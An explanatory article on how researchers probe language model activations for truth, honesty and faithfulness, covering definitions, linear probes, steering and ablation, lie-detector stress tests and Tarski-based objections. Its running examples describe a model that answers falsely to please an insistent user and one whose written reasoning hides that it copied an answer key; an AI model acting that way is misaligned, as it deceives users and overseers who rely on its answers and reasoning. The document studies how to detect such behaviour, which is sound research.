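# Truthfulness and faithfulness as internal concepts in language models

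## Truthfulness, faithfulness and how activations are studied

Language models write text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. To choose each word, a model computes a long series of intermediate numbers. Researchers have searched these numbers for representations of truth and faithfulness. They look for signs that a statement is true, that an answer is right, that a summary follows its document, or that the reasoning a model writes out is what produced its answer. Such signs would be useful because a false answer can read just as well as a true one. Each possible sign raises three questions, and answering one does not answer the others. Can an observer read the information from the model's internal numbers? Does the reading still work on new subjects and in new situations? Does the model's behaviour depend on what the observer reads?

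### One question, four answers

Suppose a user asks whether 91 is a prime number. It is not, since 7 times 13 is 91. Four models reply.

- The factoring model finds the two factors and answers no.
- The misinformed model represents 91 as prime and answers yes.
- The yielding model represents 91 as composite, but the user has insisted that it is prime, and the model answers yes.
- The copying model finds a stray line from an answer key in its prompt, "91: not prime". It answers no because of that line, yet the reasoning it writes out describes a search through the small primes.

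Truthfulness is asserting what is true. The factoring and copying models answer truthfully, but the misinformed and yielding models do not. Honesty is asserting what the model itself represents as true, so the misinformed model is honest but wrong, while the yielding model is dishonest. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) call errors like the misinformed model's capability failures, to distinguish them from dishonesty.

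*Truthful AI* (2021) puts the distinction in logical form, with one more property beside it:

Truthful: for every statement S, states(S) ⇒ true(S)

Honest: for every statement S, states(S) ⇒ believes(S)

Undeluded: for every statement S, believes(S) ⇒ true(S)

A system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful, but a system can be truthful without being either. If a model represents 91 as prime but tells a user it is composite because the user insists, its answer is truthful but dishonest. Under these definitions, a system can also spread falsehoods honestly if it believes them, which *Truthful AI* gives as one reason not to base AI standards on honesty alone.

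Belief comes in degrees, and Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, allow for that. On their definition an answer y to a question about some variable Y is honest if no other answer is more probable on the model's own picture of the world, given what it observes:

P_model(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_model(Y = y′ | observations), for every alternative y′

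A model that gives 91 a 60 per cent chance of being prime is honest when it says that 91 is prime, even though 91 is 7 × 13. Unlike truthfulness, honesty in this sense never requires knowledge that the model lacks. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments, a capable enough agent that is in a position to guess correctly will be truthful exactly when it is honest. This complicates the study of activations because the truth and the model's view of it coincide on easy questions, so researchers cannot use those questions to tell which of the two a signal tracks.

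All this requires "believes" to refer to something. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief by its behaviour, as the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pressures it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. A lie is then a statement that is inconsistent with this belief, made with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. The method needs no access to a model's activations, so it works on any model. But if a model lied and then repeated the falsehood under neutral questioning, the method would wrongly classify the lie as a mistake. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" when researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true. An internal representation of truth, if models have one, would provide that insight.

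*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) uses "honesty" more broadly, to include a model's awareness of the limits of its knowledge and its ability to express what it knows. A model can lack both and still assert only what it represents as true, a narrower property that an internal measurement could check.

### Faithfulness to a text and faithfulness of reasoning

Source faithfulness is agreement between an answer and the text the model was given. If a user pastes in a page that mistakenly lists 91 as a prime and asks how the page classifies it, the answer "prime" is faithful but false. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, count any part of a summary that its document does not support as a hallucination, even if it is correct. In one of their examples, a summary correctly dates a London mayoral election to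 2016, but the article never mentions the date. They are willing to accept such additions when accurate, and they report that the field has not agreed on whether to do so. Faithfulness and truth conflict most sharply when the supplied evidence contradicts what the model learned in training, a case that *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) singles out. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) extends faithfulness to include consistency with the user's instructions and with the model's own earlier text.

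Reasoning faithfulness is agreement between a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, and whatever actually produced the answer. The copying model's reasoning is not faithful, although its search through the small primes is good arithmetic that a reader would find no fault in. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call that quality plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people. They define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and argue that human judgement of an explanation measures only its plausibility. They also want researchers to grade faithfulness by degree, since every explanation simplifies and a strictly faithful one may never be found.

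*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the written steps, and unfaithful when the prompt influences the answer directly, as the answer-key line does in the copying model.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions on a faithful chain of thought. Its steps must be relevant, so that replacing one with its negation would change the answer. The answer must depend on the reasoning, not merely come after it. The reasoning must be complete, disclosing every critical cause of the answer, though not every computation. And it should be sound, meaning that it follows the standards of good inference. They concede that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason badly. This seems right, and the definition is cleaner without soundness. If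 the misinformed model writes that no prime below ten divides 91, and concludes from this that 91 is prime, its chain of thought is faithful even though the reasoning is bad.

Unfaithful reasoning also doesn't amount to lying. The copying model may well represent its answer as true, and it may have no representation of how it reached that answer. Nobody can directly observe how a model reaches an answer, so researchers use proxies to test for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the conclusions drawn from these proxies can vary across tasks and models.

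### What a "truth" signal may concern

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) define what they mean by truth using examples such as the false statement "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". If a user asks whether this statement is true and the model replies "False", the reply is correct. A signal for the truth of what the model reads should therefore be low in this case, while a signal for the correctness of what it writes should be high. Marks and Tegmark study only statements that the model reads, and they expressly exclude correct question answering, deception, and compliance with a request for a wrong answer.

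Instructing a model to lie separates the truth of a statement from the correctness of the model's reply. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) gave a model such instructions and labelled its activations by whether the statement was true, even though the model was replying with the opposite of the truth.

A signal may also reflect honesty as a topic. A news story about perjury, or a prompt that contains the word "honest", can shift a model's activations whether or not anything in it is false. To find a concept such as truthfulness, Zou and colleagues use the same template to ask the model how much truthfulness each example contains. They suggest reading the activation at the word "truthfulness", among other places. Because the word appears with true and false examples alike, it cannot separate them on its own. To find honest conduct, however, they compare the model's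 activations under two instructions. The difference may reflect the wording of the instructions as well as what the model does in response.

### Layers, positions and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes the token at each position through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer and position, the model's state is a list of numbers, commonly thousands of them, called an activation. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is an arrow in that space along which some property may vary. A truth direction would separate the activations of true statements from those of false ones.

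Each layer adds to the activation and does not replace it. In the account that Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) made standard, a running total called the residual stream travels up through the layers at each position, and every layer reads from it and adds its output. Within a layer, an attention step first brings in information from earlier positions, and a small network (an MLP) then works on each position by itself:

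x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Later layers can use whatever an early layer adds to the residual stream, unless one of them cancels it. This makes the residual stream a convenient place to read activations and intervene on them, though Campbell and colleagues read single components of the attention step instead. After the last layer, a final step turns the activation into a score for each possible next token.

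The choice of position also matters, because these models process text from left to right. The activation at "Denver" cannot reflect the later word "Vietnam". Marks and Tegmark use the activation at the punctuation mark that closes the statement. Zou and colleagues by default use the one at the last position before the model's answer.

### Reading a direction

The simplest way to get a direction from labelled examples is to average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

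v = mean(true) − mean(false)

The dot product v·h, which multiplies matching entries of v and an activation h and adds up the results, then gives h a score. A linear probe does the same with weights that come out of training. In a logistic probe the score becomes a probability:

p(true) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until p is high on the true examples and low on the false ones.

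The vectors w and v can point in different directions. If another property, such as the statement's length, varies along a direction that partly overlaps with truth, logistic training will tilt w to cancel the interference. Marks and Tegmark point out that w may then classify well without being the direction along which truth itself varies. They therefore keep v as the candidate direction. Where new data resemble the training data, they correct only the boundary, using the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the entries of the activations vary together, so the score becomes v·Σ⁻¹h.

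Unlike accuracy, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on where a probe's threshold is set. It is the probability that the probe scores a random true example above a random false one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A value near 0 means the probe consistently separates true from false examples but ranks them backwards.

Sparse autoencoders find directions without labels. Researchers train a small network to rebuild each activation from a large stock of learned directions, under a penalty for using many of them at once:

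h ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with nearly every f equal to zero

Each direction d is an SAE feature, f is its strength on the activation, and c is a constant. A researcher or another model proposes a label for a feature after inspecting the texts on which it is strong, so the name "honesty feature" is an interpretation of those texts.

### Changing a direction

Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs:

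h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α reverses its direction. Marks and Tegmark scale their direction so that adding it once gives the average false statement the same probe score as the average true one. Strong steering can do general damage. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that applying the vector indiscriminately at strengths of 1.5 and above collapsed performance on entailment, the task of judging whether a conclusion follows.

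Ablation by projection removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

h′ = h − ((v·h)/(v·v)) v

*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes the usual practice as removing the component along v at every layer and position. Otherwise, a later layer could add it back. If v is the difference between the two mean activations, removing the component makes those means equal. By a theorem that Marks and Tegmark cite, no linear probe can then do better than a constant guess on those data, though a nonlinear probe might.

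Adding a large enough vector in any direction may change a model's behaviour, so a random direction of the same length is the natural comparison. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, made this comparison in a study of how a Llama model responds to certain prompts, which is a separate matter from truth. Adding the probe's direction raised the rate of the behaviour from 0 to 86 per cent, and removing it cut the natural rate by more than half. The random direction had no effect.

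### A worked example in two dimensions

In an invented example, a model's activations have only two entries, h₁ and h₂. Across four labelled statements, the activations average (3, 2) for the true statements and (1, 1) for the false ones. The difference between these averages is v = (3, 2) − (1, 1) = (2, 1), so the score v·h is 2h₁ + h₂.

| Statement | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True | (2, 3) | 7 |
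| True | (4, 1) | 9 |
| False | (0, 1) | 1 |
| False | (2, 1) | 5 |
| Fifth, unlabelled | (1, 2) | 4 |
| Fifth, steered with α = 1 | (3, 3) | 9 |
| Fifth, ablated | (−0.6, 1.2) | 0 |

The midpoint of the two averages, (2, 1.5), scores 5.5, which can serve as the threshold. Both true statements score above it and both false ones score below it. The true statement scores higher in all four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 1.

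The fifth statement scores 4, so the probe classifies it as false. With w = v and b = −5.5, the logistic formula gives it a probability of σ(−1.5), or about 0.18, of being true. Each unit of α adds v·v = 5 to the score, so steering reaches the boundary at α = 0.3 and raises the probability to about 0.97 at α = 1.

Ablation gives every statement, including the fifth, a score of 0. This is below the threshold of 5.5, so the probe classifies them all as false. Removing a direction therefore biases the probe towards one class unless the researcher first shifts the data so that zero lies between the classes.

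A change of topic can also make the threshold unsuitable. Suppose the four labelled statements are about cities, and matching statements about rivers sit 3 units further along the first axis. Each river statement then scores 6 higher than its city counterpart, giving 13 and 15 for the true statements and 7 and 11 for the false ones. The AUROC is still 1, but the probe classifies all four river statements as true, so its accuracy is 50%.

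The example so far leaves out the model's later layers. Suppose they compute h₁ − 2h₂ to select the word "true" or "false". For the fifth statement, this is 1 − 4 = −3 before steering and 3 − 6 = −3 after. Steering flips the probe's classification but doesn't change the model's answer, because the later layers read a direction at right angles to v. Suppose instead that they compute h₁ + h₂, and the model answers "true" when the sum is above 4. Steering raises the sum for the fifth statement from 3 to 6, so the model's answer flips along with the probe's classification.

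The activations, the direction and the AUROC are the same in both models. In the model that computes h₁ − 2h₂, truth can be decoded from the activations, but the model doesn't use it to produce its output. To distinguish the two models, a researcher has to intervene on the running model or examine its later layers. Even a successful intervention doesn't settle whether v should be called a representation of truth.

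## What would show that a model represents truth or faithfulness

Philosophers have proposed conditions that a direction such as v must meet to count as a representation. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding requires that the activations carry information about the property, that the model use this information to do its task, and that it be possible for an activation to misrepresent the property. Harding had mostly grammatical properties in mind, such as whether a subject is singular. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) deal with truth itself and ask when an internal state is enough like a belief to be called one. They require accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, which a state can satisfy to different degrees.

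### The criteria applied to one probe

The invented two-dimensional model can serve as a test case. Its probe scores an activation as 2h₁ + h₂ and classifies a statement as true if the score is above 5.5.

Information is the easiest condition to meet. Harding measures it by how much the activations h reduce uncertainty about the property Z:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Nobody can calculate H(Z | h) directly for a large model, but a probe's expected loss is never smaller than it, so a low enough loss guarantees that the activations carry some information about Z. Suppose the four labelled city statements are a fair sample. Half of them are true, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The logistic probe gives the two true statements a 0.82 and 0.97 probability of being true, and the two false ones 0.01 and 0.38, so its average loss is about 0.26 bits. The activations therefore carry at least 1 − 0.26 = 0.74 bits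 of information about whether a statement is true.

Finding information about truth in a model's activations is only weak evidence that the model represents truth. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows, under a mild assumption, that a model's internal representations hold exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. The same reasoning extends to truth. If an activation preserves the digits in "91 is prime", anyone who can factor 91 could use it to tell that the statement is false, even if the model never worked that out. The paper concludes that researchers should use the best probe available, without artificial limits, which is good advice for measuring how much information is present. Harding favours small, linear probes because they are meant to stand in for the way later layers might decode the information.

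Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion corresponds to the information criterion. They require accuracy only on questions whose answers people know and the model should know too. Similarly, someone interpreting an unknown language would start with sentences about whether it is raining before trying sentences about monetary policy.

A probe is coherent if the probabilities it assigns are consistent with each other. If it gives "Lyon is in France" a probability of 0.82, it should give "Lyon is not in France" about 0.18, and "Lyon is in France and Lima is in Peru" no more than 0.82. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change its probability. Researchers can check coherence without knowing which statements are true. For example, the probabilities that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and that it is odd should add up to about 1. Fitting a probe to four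 plain statements does not guarantee coherence, and some probes fitted to plain sentences have failed on negated ones.

Uniformity means that the same way of decoding works across subjects. A direction that reversed its sign between statements about cities and statements about rivers would fail this requirement. The river statements in the invented example are a milder case, since only the threshold is wrong for them. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A model that tracked truth with a different code for every subject would have beliefs in some sense, but it would have no single representation of truth for a researcher to find.

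Showing that a model uses information about a property requires an intervention. Harding's test removes that information, leaves other information roughly intact, and checks that the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, if the property is whether the subject is singular or plural, a model that should write "is" should now split its probability between "is" and "are". A switch to "was" would be a different kind of damage. By this standard, ablation by projection is the wrong intervention for the sample probe, because the probe then gives every statement a 0.4 per cent chance of being true, which is more certain than before. Moving every score to 5.5 is better, because the probe then gives each statement an even chance. This changes nothing in the model whose later layers compute h₁ − 2h₂, but in the model that computes h₁ + h₂, the average sum goes from 5 for true statements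 and 2 for false ones to 3.5 for both.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) uses an analogy to explain why it matters how a model uses its representations. A forecaster predicts stocks by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are excellent and depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them and keeps investing according to his own tips. Similarly, a probe may extract the truth from activations that the model's later layers use in some other way.

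For truth, changing the representation should also affect more than the model's use of the words "true" and "false". Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model what to carry in the rain while a researcher pushes its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was using the representation as a belief. They concede that it is often hard to predict how the model's behaviour should change. For example, more accurate beliefs would help a deceptive model deceive.

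Suppose the fifth statement in the invented example is true. The probe gave it a probability of 0.18, and the model that computes h₁ + h₂ answered "false". Adding v once corrects both. If the intervention changed nothing else in the activation, Harding would say that the original activation misrepresented the statement.

Philosophers disagree about whether the capacity to misrepresent should be a separate condition. Herrmann and Levinstein find it redundant, since anything that can mark a sentence as true or false can mark it wrongly. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything on their own. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* raises a deeper objection, that a language model is not making a mistake by its own standards when it predicts the next token well. A model that continues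 a web page with a popular myth may be predicting that page perfectly. Harding avoids this problem by specifying the task in advance. The state that leads to the myth is an error if the task is to answer factual questions, but not if the task is to predict web pages. Anyone who claims that a model misrepresents the truth therefore has to specify the task.

### Properties that coincide with truth

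Levinstein and Herrmann's 2023 paper gives the main reason to require more than accuracy from a probe. Researchers train probes on sentences they can label with confidence, which excludes sentences like "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices". The true sentences that remain also tend to be widely believed, easy to look up and socially acceptable to assert. A probe that tracked "true and easily verified online" or "accepted by the scientific community" would therefore score very well on such data. If the labellers share a popular misconception, their errors will even make a probe for popular belief score higher than a probe for truth.

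Adding coherence doesn't eliminate the rivals. For any statement x and any property P of statements, the probability rules give

Pr(x ∧ P(x)) + Pr(¬x ∨ ¬P(x)) = 1

A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore be perfectly coherent, provided that its opposite is "false or not commonly believed".

Some of these rivals are more plausible than others. Training rewards a model for predicting text, so information about what people tend to write is useful at every step. It is harder to see why a model would compute "true and in the style of Wikipedia". The serious rivals are the ones with an obvious use in prediction, and for each of them researchers can write sentences in which it differs from truth.

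| Rival property | False, but has the rival property | True, but lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Commonly asserted | "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon." | "8,633 is 89 times 97." |
| Plausible | "Reno, Nevada, is east of Los Angeles." | "Reno, Nevada, is west of Los Angeles." |
| Expected by the user | "91 is prime", said to a user who insists on it | "91 is not prime", said to the same user |
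| Believed by a character | "The Sun goes round the Earth", said by a medieval astronomer in a story | "The Earth goes round the Sun", said by the same astronomer |

A truth signal should be low throughout the middle column and high throughout the right-hand column. A researcher can also keep the sentence the same and change the setting, which includes the user's expectation and the character's belief. For example, "91 is prime" should get the same score whether or not the user has insisted that it is true.

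A probe that seems to detect truth might instead detect the model's own beliefs, which are what researchers want to measure when detecting dishonesty. If a model wrongly represents 91 as prime, a belief signal would be high for "91 is prime", while a truth signal would be low. A probe that is right even about questions the model gets wrong might be computing answers that the model itself had not.

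Some concepts that a model might represent instead of truth are almost impossible to separate from it. To rule out "true and verifiable", a researcher would need true sentences that nobody can verify, but could not label them as true. A private fact, such as the number of coins in the researcher's drawer, would not help, because the model would have no information about it.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built tests of this kind, where a rival property points the opposite way from truth. They applied the tests to eight published probes and to a version of one that they had adapted to chat.

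- For likelihood, the prompt shows questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so that a false answer becomes the more probable continuation.
- For a character's belief, the prompt describes someone who privately holds a false belief, but doesn't tell the model to voice it.
- For compliance, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the candidate answers are "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but obeys it.

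On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on plain true and false statements, following Marks and Tegmark among others, had an AUROC of 0.982 on the likelihood test, 0.621 on the character's belief and 0.070 on compliance. Zou and colleagues' honesty direction scored 0.588, 1.000 and 0.069 on the same tests. All but one of the earlier probes fell below 0.4 on compliance, and the exception ranked the answers completely backwards on the character's belief. Because truth and compliance favor opposite answers in every pair, low scores on compliance mean that the probes respond more strongly to compliance, or something close to it, than to truth, though they may still contain information about truth.

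Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on additional questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer. It scored 1.000 on all three tests, which they say is not very surprising because they had designed its training data to separate these properties from truth. A probe could also pass all three tests by tracking some other property that they don't cover. On Gemma 4 31B, a probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three, but scored 0.171 when true and false answers both followed a prompt that set up a misinformed persona.

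### Tarski's theorem and truth probes

A more radical objection holds that no probe could pass every such test. Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, starts from a theorem that the logician Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s: no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own complete truth predicate, a phrase that applies to all of its true sentences and no others. Jansma carries the proof over to a probe that outputs TRUE or FALSE for any sentence. English can describe the probe, so it contains this sentence, here called D:

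"The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

If the probe outputs FALSE for D, then D is true, and if it outputs TRUE, then D is false, so the probe is wrong either way. Jansma concludes that no definable probe can exactly capture truth for a language rich enough to describe the probe and its outputs. The argument doesn't assume the probe is linear, so it isn't limited to directions, despite the paper's title.

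Jansma presents D as a paradox, but it is milder than the liar paradox. "This sentence is false" has no consistent truth value in ordinary logic, whereas D has one that anybody can find by running the probe. The probe gets D wrong. Similarly, a person who must reply yes or no to "Will you answer no to this question?" will answer wrongly, but this does not show that people cannot tell truth from falsehood.

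The argument therefore doesn't apply to probes meant for ordinary factual sentences. It needs a sentence about the probe's own output, and "Denver is in Vietnam" isn't one. Tarski's theorem also allows a richer language to define truth for a poorer one that cannot describe it. Jansma's own small experiment is consistent with this. A probe trained on 120 sentences, using activations from the model Qwen3.5-4B, classified 94 per cent of 36 new sentences correctly. It also scored "This sentence is written in English" accurately, but its scores for sentences like D were erratic. Its only mistakes among the 36 were in arithmetic, such as classifying "five times seven is thirty-five" as false, and were unrelated to Tarski's theorem.

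Deciding which sentences count as "ordinary" takes some care. *aspects of paradox* discusses a sentence that is paradoxical only because of the line it is written on. Similarly, "The probe marks the first sentence of file 12 as false" is a harmless report unless it is itself the first sentence of file 12. Such a sentence could appear in a transcript where a model discusses its own monitoring, though surely not often.

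Many probes output a probability, and Jansma considers whether degrees of truth would help avoid paradoxes. If negation turns a value x into 1 − x, then "This sentence is not true" can consistently have the value 0.5. But "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" has no consistent value, because a score below 0.5 would make it completely true and any other score would make it completely false. Jansma concludes that degrees of truth give no satisfying protection against paradox.

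Earlier work in logic was more optimistic about probabilities. Paul Christiano and three co-authors showed that a language can contain its own "subjective probability" function, although it cannot contain its own truth predicate. They argued that very little is lost by using probability instead, because people must treat most meaningful assertions as uncertain anyway, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). A probe can also have more than two outputs, like the multiclass probe that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025). If a probe could output "neither" for D, its classification would be incomplete but not false. A probe doesn't need to be infallible anyway, and on Harding's criteria a representation has to be capable of error.

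### Why faithfulness is harder

Truth, like faithfulness, depends on something outside the sentence, but the facts about Denver are the same in every prompt, so a model can learn in training that "Denver is in Vietnam" is false. The answer "The shop closes at six" may be faithful to one notice and unfaithful to another, so the model has to compare it with the notice in the prompt.

A small calculation shows what this comparison requires. Let t be 1 if the notice says six and −1 if it says eight, and let a be 1 or −1 in the same way for the answer. The answer is faithful when t and a agree. Suppose that the activation contains t and a but nothing that combines them. A linear probe then computes

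w₁t + w₂a + b

The scores of the two faithful cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2b, and so do the scores of the two unfaithful cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The two classes therefore have the same average score whatever the weights are, so no threshold can separate them. A linear probe can succeed only if the model has already computed something like the product ta, which is 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. This makes pairing every answer with every text a demanding test. If the pairs are unbalanced, a probe may do well using only the answer or only the text.

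Reasoning faithfulness depends on whether the written steps match the process that produced the answer, and the prompt doesn't describe that process. To represent its own unfaithfulness, the copying model would need to represent that its answer came from the answer key, that its reasoning describes a search through the small primes, and that the two differ.

Training a probe for faithfulness is difficult because people cannot supply the labels. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood a model well enough to judge whether an explanation of it was faithful would not need the explanation. People can judge plausibility instead, so a probe trained on human ratings of chains of thought would learn to detect plausible reasoning.

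An explanation can help its readers without being faithful, so measuring helpfulness doesn't solve the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing and do better with the system's help, but the highlighting would not reflect how the model reached its answers. Researchers can get better labels by experiment. If deleting the line "91: not prime" changes the copying model's answer, they learn that the line mattered, however good the written reasoning looks.

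### Three weaker finds

A researcher looking for faithfulness may instead find a feature for talk about sincerity. Golechha and Dao (2024), in *Challenges in Mechanistically Interpreting Model Representations*, used Zou and colleagues' method to extract a "dishonesty" direction from Mistral-7B-Instruct. They asked the model whether a user who had taken credit for a colleague's work should admit it to the boss. The answer was normally yes, but it changed to no when they added the direction at layer 15. The intervention worked on all 20 requests for advice they tried. They also checked whether the direction merely promotes dishonest-sounding words. The words it promoted most were "fake" and "secret", but their probabilities were below 1 per cent and the next entries were apparently arbitrary fragments, so they rejected that explanation.

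A model that advises someone to conceal a lie is not necessarily being dishonest, even by Golechha and Dao's definition, because it may represent the advice as good. The result is at least as consistent with a direction that represents approving of dishonesty as with one that represents being dishonest. A factual question in which nobody's honesty is at issue would be a better test.

A tendency to follow a text or mention hints is close to faithfulness because it affects the same behaviour. If adding a direction makes a model repeat its document more often, its answers become more faithful on average, but the direction may only strengthen copying, without tracking whether a particular answer matches the document. A researcher can test this by holding the tendency fixed and checking whether the activation differs between the model's faithful and unfaithful answers. Likewise, a model that says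 it used every hint in its prompt, including those that had no effect on its answer, discloses more without describing its reasoning more faithfully.

A signal of mismatch involves a comparison, so it comes closest to source faithfulness. But the model may be comparing words rather than meaning. If the source reads "The dog bit the man", the answer "The man bit the dog" is unfaithful even though it shares all the source's words, while "A dog sank its teeth into him" is faithful even though it shares few. If the signal appears while the model is still reading the source, it may instead mark a conflict between the source and what the model learned in training, since it cannot concern an answer the model hasn't begun to form.

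It is hard to tell whether one of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested detects falsehood or contradiction of the prompt. Its training data, from Cundy and Gleave, contain 129,776 replies that either repeat or contradict information in the system prompt, so it could have learned to detect contradiction instead of falsehood. It scored 0.032 on the compliance test, where the correct answer departs from the prompt's instruction, as a probe that detects contradiction might. But it scored 1.000 on the test of a character's belief, where the correct answer contradicts a belief described in the prompt, so it does not react to every contradiction.

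For reasoning, a mismatch signal may miss the unfaithful cases altogether. It might detect a chain of thought that argues for one answer and ends with another, but the copying model's reasoning fully supports its answer, so there would be no mismatch to detect.

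## Reading truth from labelled statements

The most common way to look for a truth direction is to record a model's activations on sentences that people have labelled true or false, then train a probe to tell the two classes apart. This tests whether truth can be decoded from the activations. The result depends heavily on which sentences the researchers write and where in the model they record activations.

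### The standard experiment

In a typical set of labelled statements, Marks and Tegmark took cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants and wrote one true sentence and one false sentence about each, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China." Every sentence follows the same template, so its style doesn't reveal whether it is true, but the country it names could. China has many large cities, so if every country were equally likely to appear in a false sentence, most sentences ending in "China" would be true. They therefore chose countries for the false sentences in proportion to how often each one appears in the true sentences.

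Compound sentences need similar care. "It is the case both that A and that B" is true only if both halves are. If the halves were independent and each true half the time, only a quarter of the compounds would be true. Marks and Tegmark kept the halves independent but made each true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so that half of the compounds are true.

The next step is to choose a layer and a word position. Marks and Tegmark did this by swapping activations in LLaMA-2-13B. They asked the model to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as TRUE or FALSE, then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the sentence true. They copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one layer and position at a time, and measured how far each copy moved the answer towards TRUE.

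The copies had an effect at the city's name, at the end of the sentence, and at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Marks and Tegmark chose the end of the sentence because an activation there can reflect the whole statement without being the answer. In this model, they read the activation at the full stop in layer 15. When they used the last word instead, the most visible pattern sometimes reflected which country the sentence named, regardless of whether the sentence was true.

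Other researchers choose the layer by a formula, which compares the distance between the classes with the spread inside each one:

R = (‖m_true − m‖² + ‖m_false − m‖²) / (variance of true + variance of false)

Here m_true and m_false are the average activations of the two classes, and m is the overall average. A high R means the classes form two tight clusters that are far apart.

Finally, the researchers fit the probe on part of the data and test it on the rest. Marks and Tegmark fitted theirs on a random 80 per cent of a data set. A high score on the other 20 per cent is not very informative, because those sentences share their topic and template with the training sentences. A harder test uses a topic or sentence form that is absent from the training data.

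### Six topics, with one held out

Early work tested truth classifiers on topics they had not been trained on. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) argued that a model needs some internal notion of truth to predict text. For example, a writer who has just written "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to add that this is an old misconception, while one who has written "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to other planets.

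Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) later showed in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that this kind of pressure can produce a truth direction. They trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. The model memorised individual facts within a few steps, then more slowly learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions of the text that followed.

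Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 sentences on six topics. For five topics, they turned entries from a table of facts into true sentences and made false ones by substituting a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For the sixth, scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and their opposites, and two people checked the results. Their probe was a small nonlinear neural network with three hidden layers. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for every topic with activations from each of five layers. The table gives each model's results for the layer with the best average.

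| Held-out topic | Sentences | OPT-6.7b, layer 20 | Llama 2 7B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,458 | 81.3% | 92.2% |
| Inventions | 876 | 72.7% | 89.4% |
| Chemical elements | 930 | 62.0% | 69.4% |
| Animals | 1,008 | 60.6% | 77.7% |
| Companies | 1,200 | 81.2% | 86.6% |
| Scientific facts | 612 | 68.2% | 82.5% |
| Average | | 71.0% | 83.0% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent. A probe with the same design, trained on the outputs of BERT, an older and smaller language model, averaged 54 per cent, so the wording of the sentences revealed little about whether they were true. Prompting OPT for the answer, with a few labelled examples, also gave 54 per cent. The paper's title is based on the 17-point gap between prompting OPT and probing it, though the experiment involved no lying, since OPT only processed sentences that other people had written.

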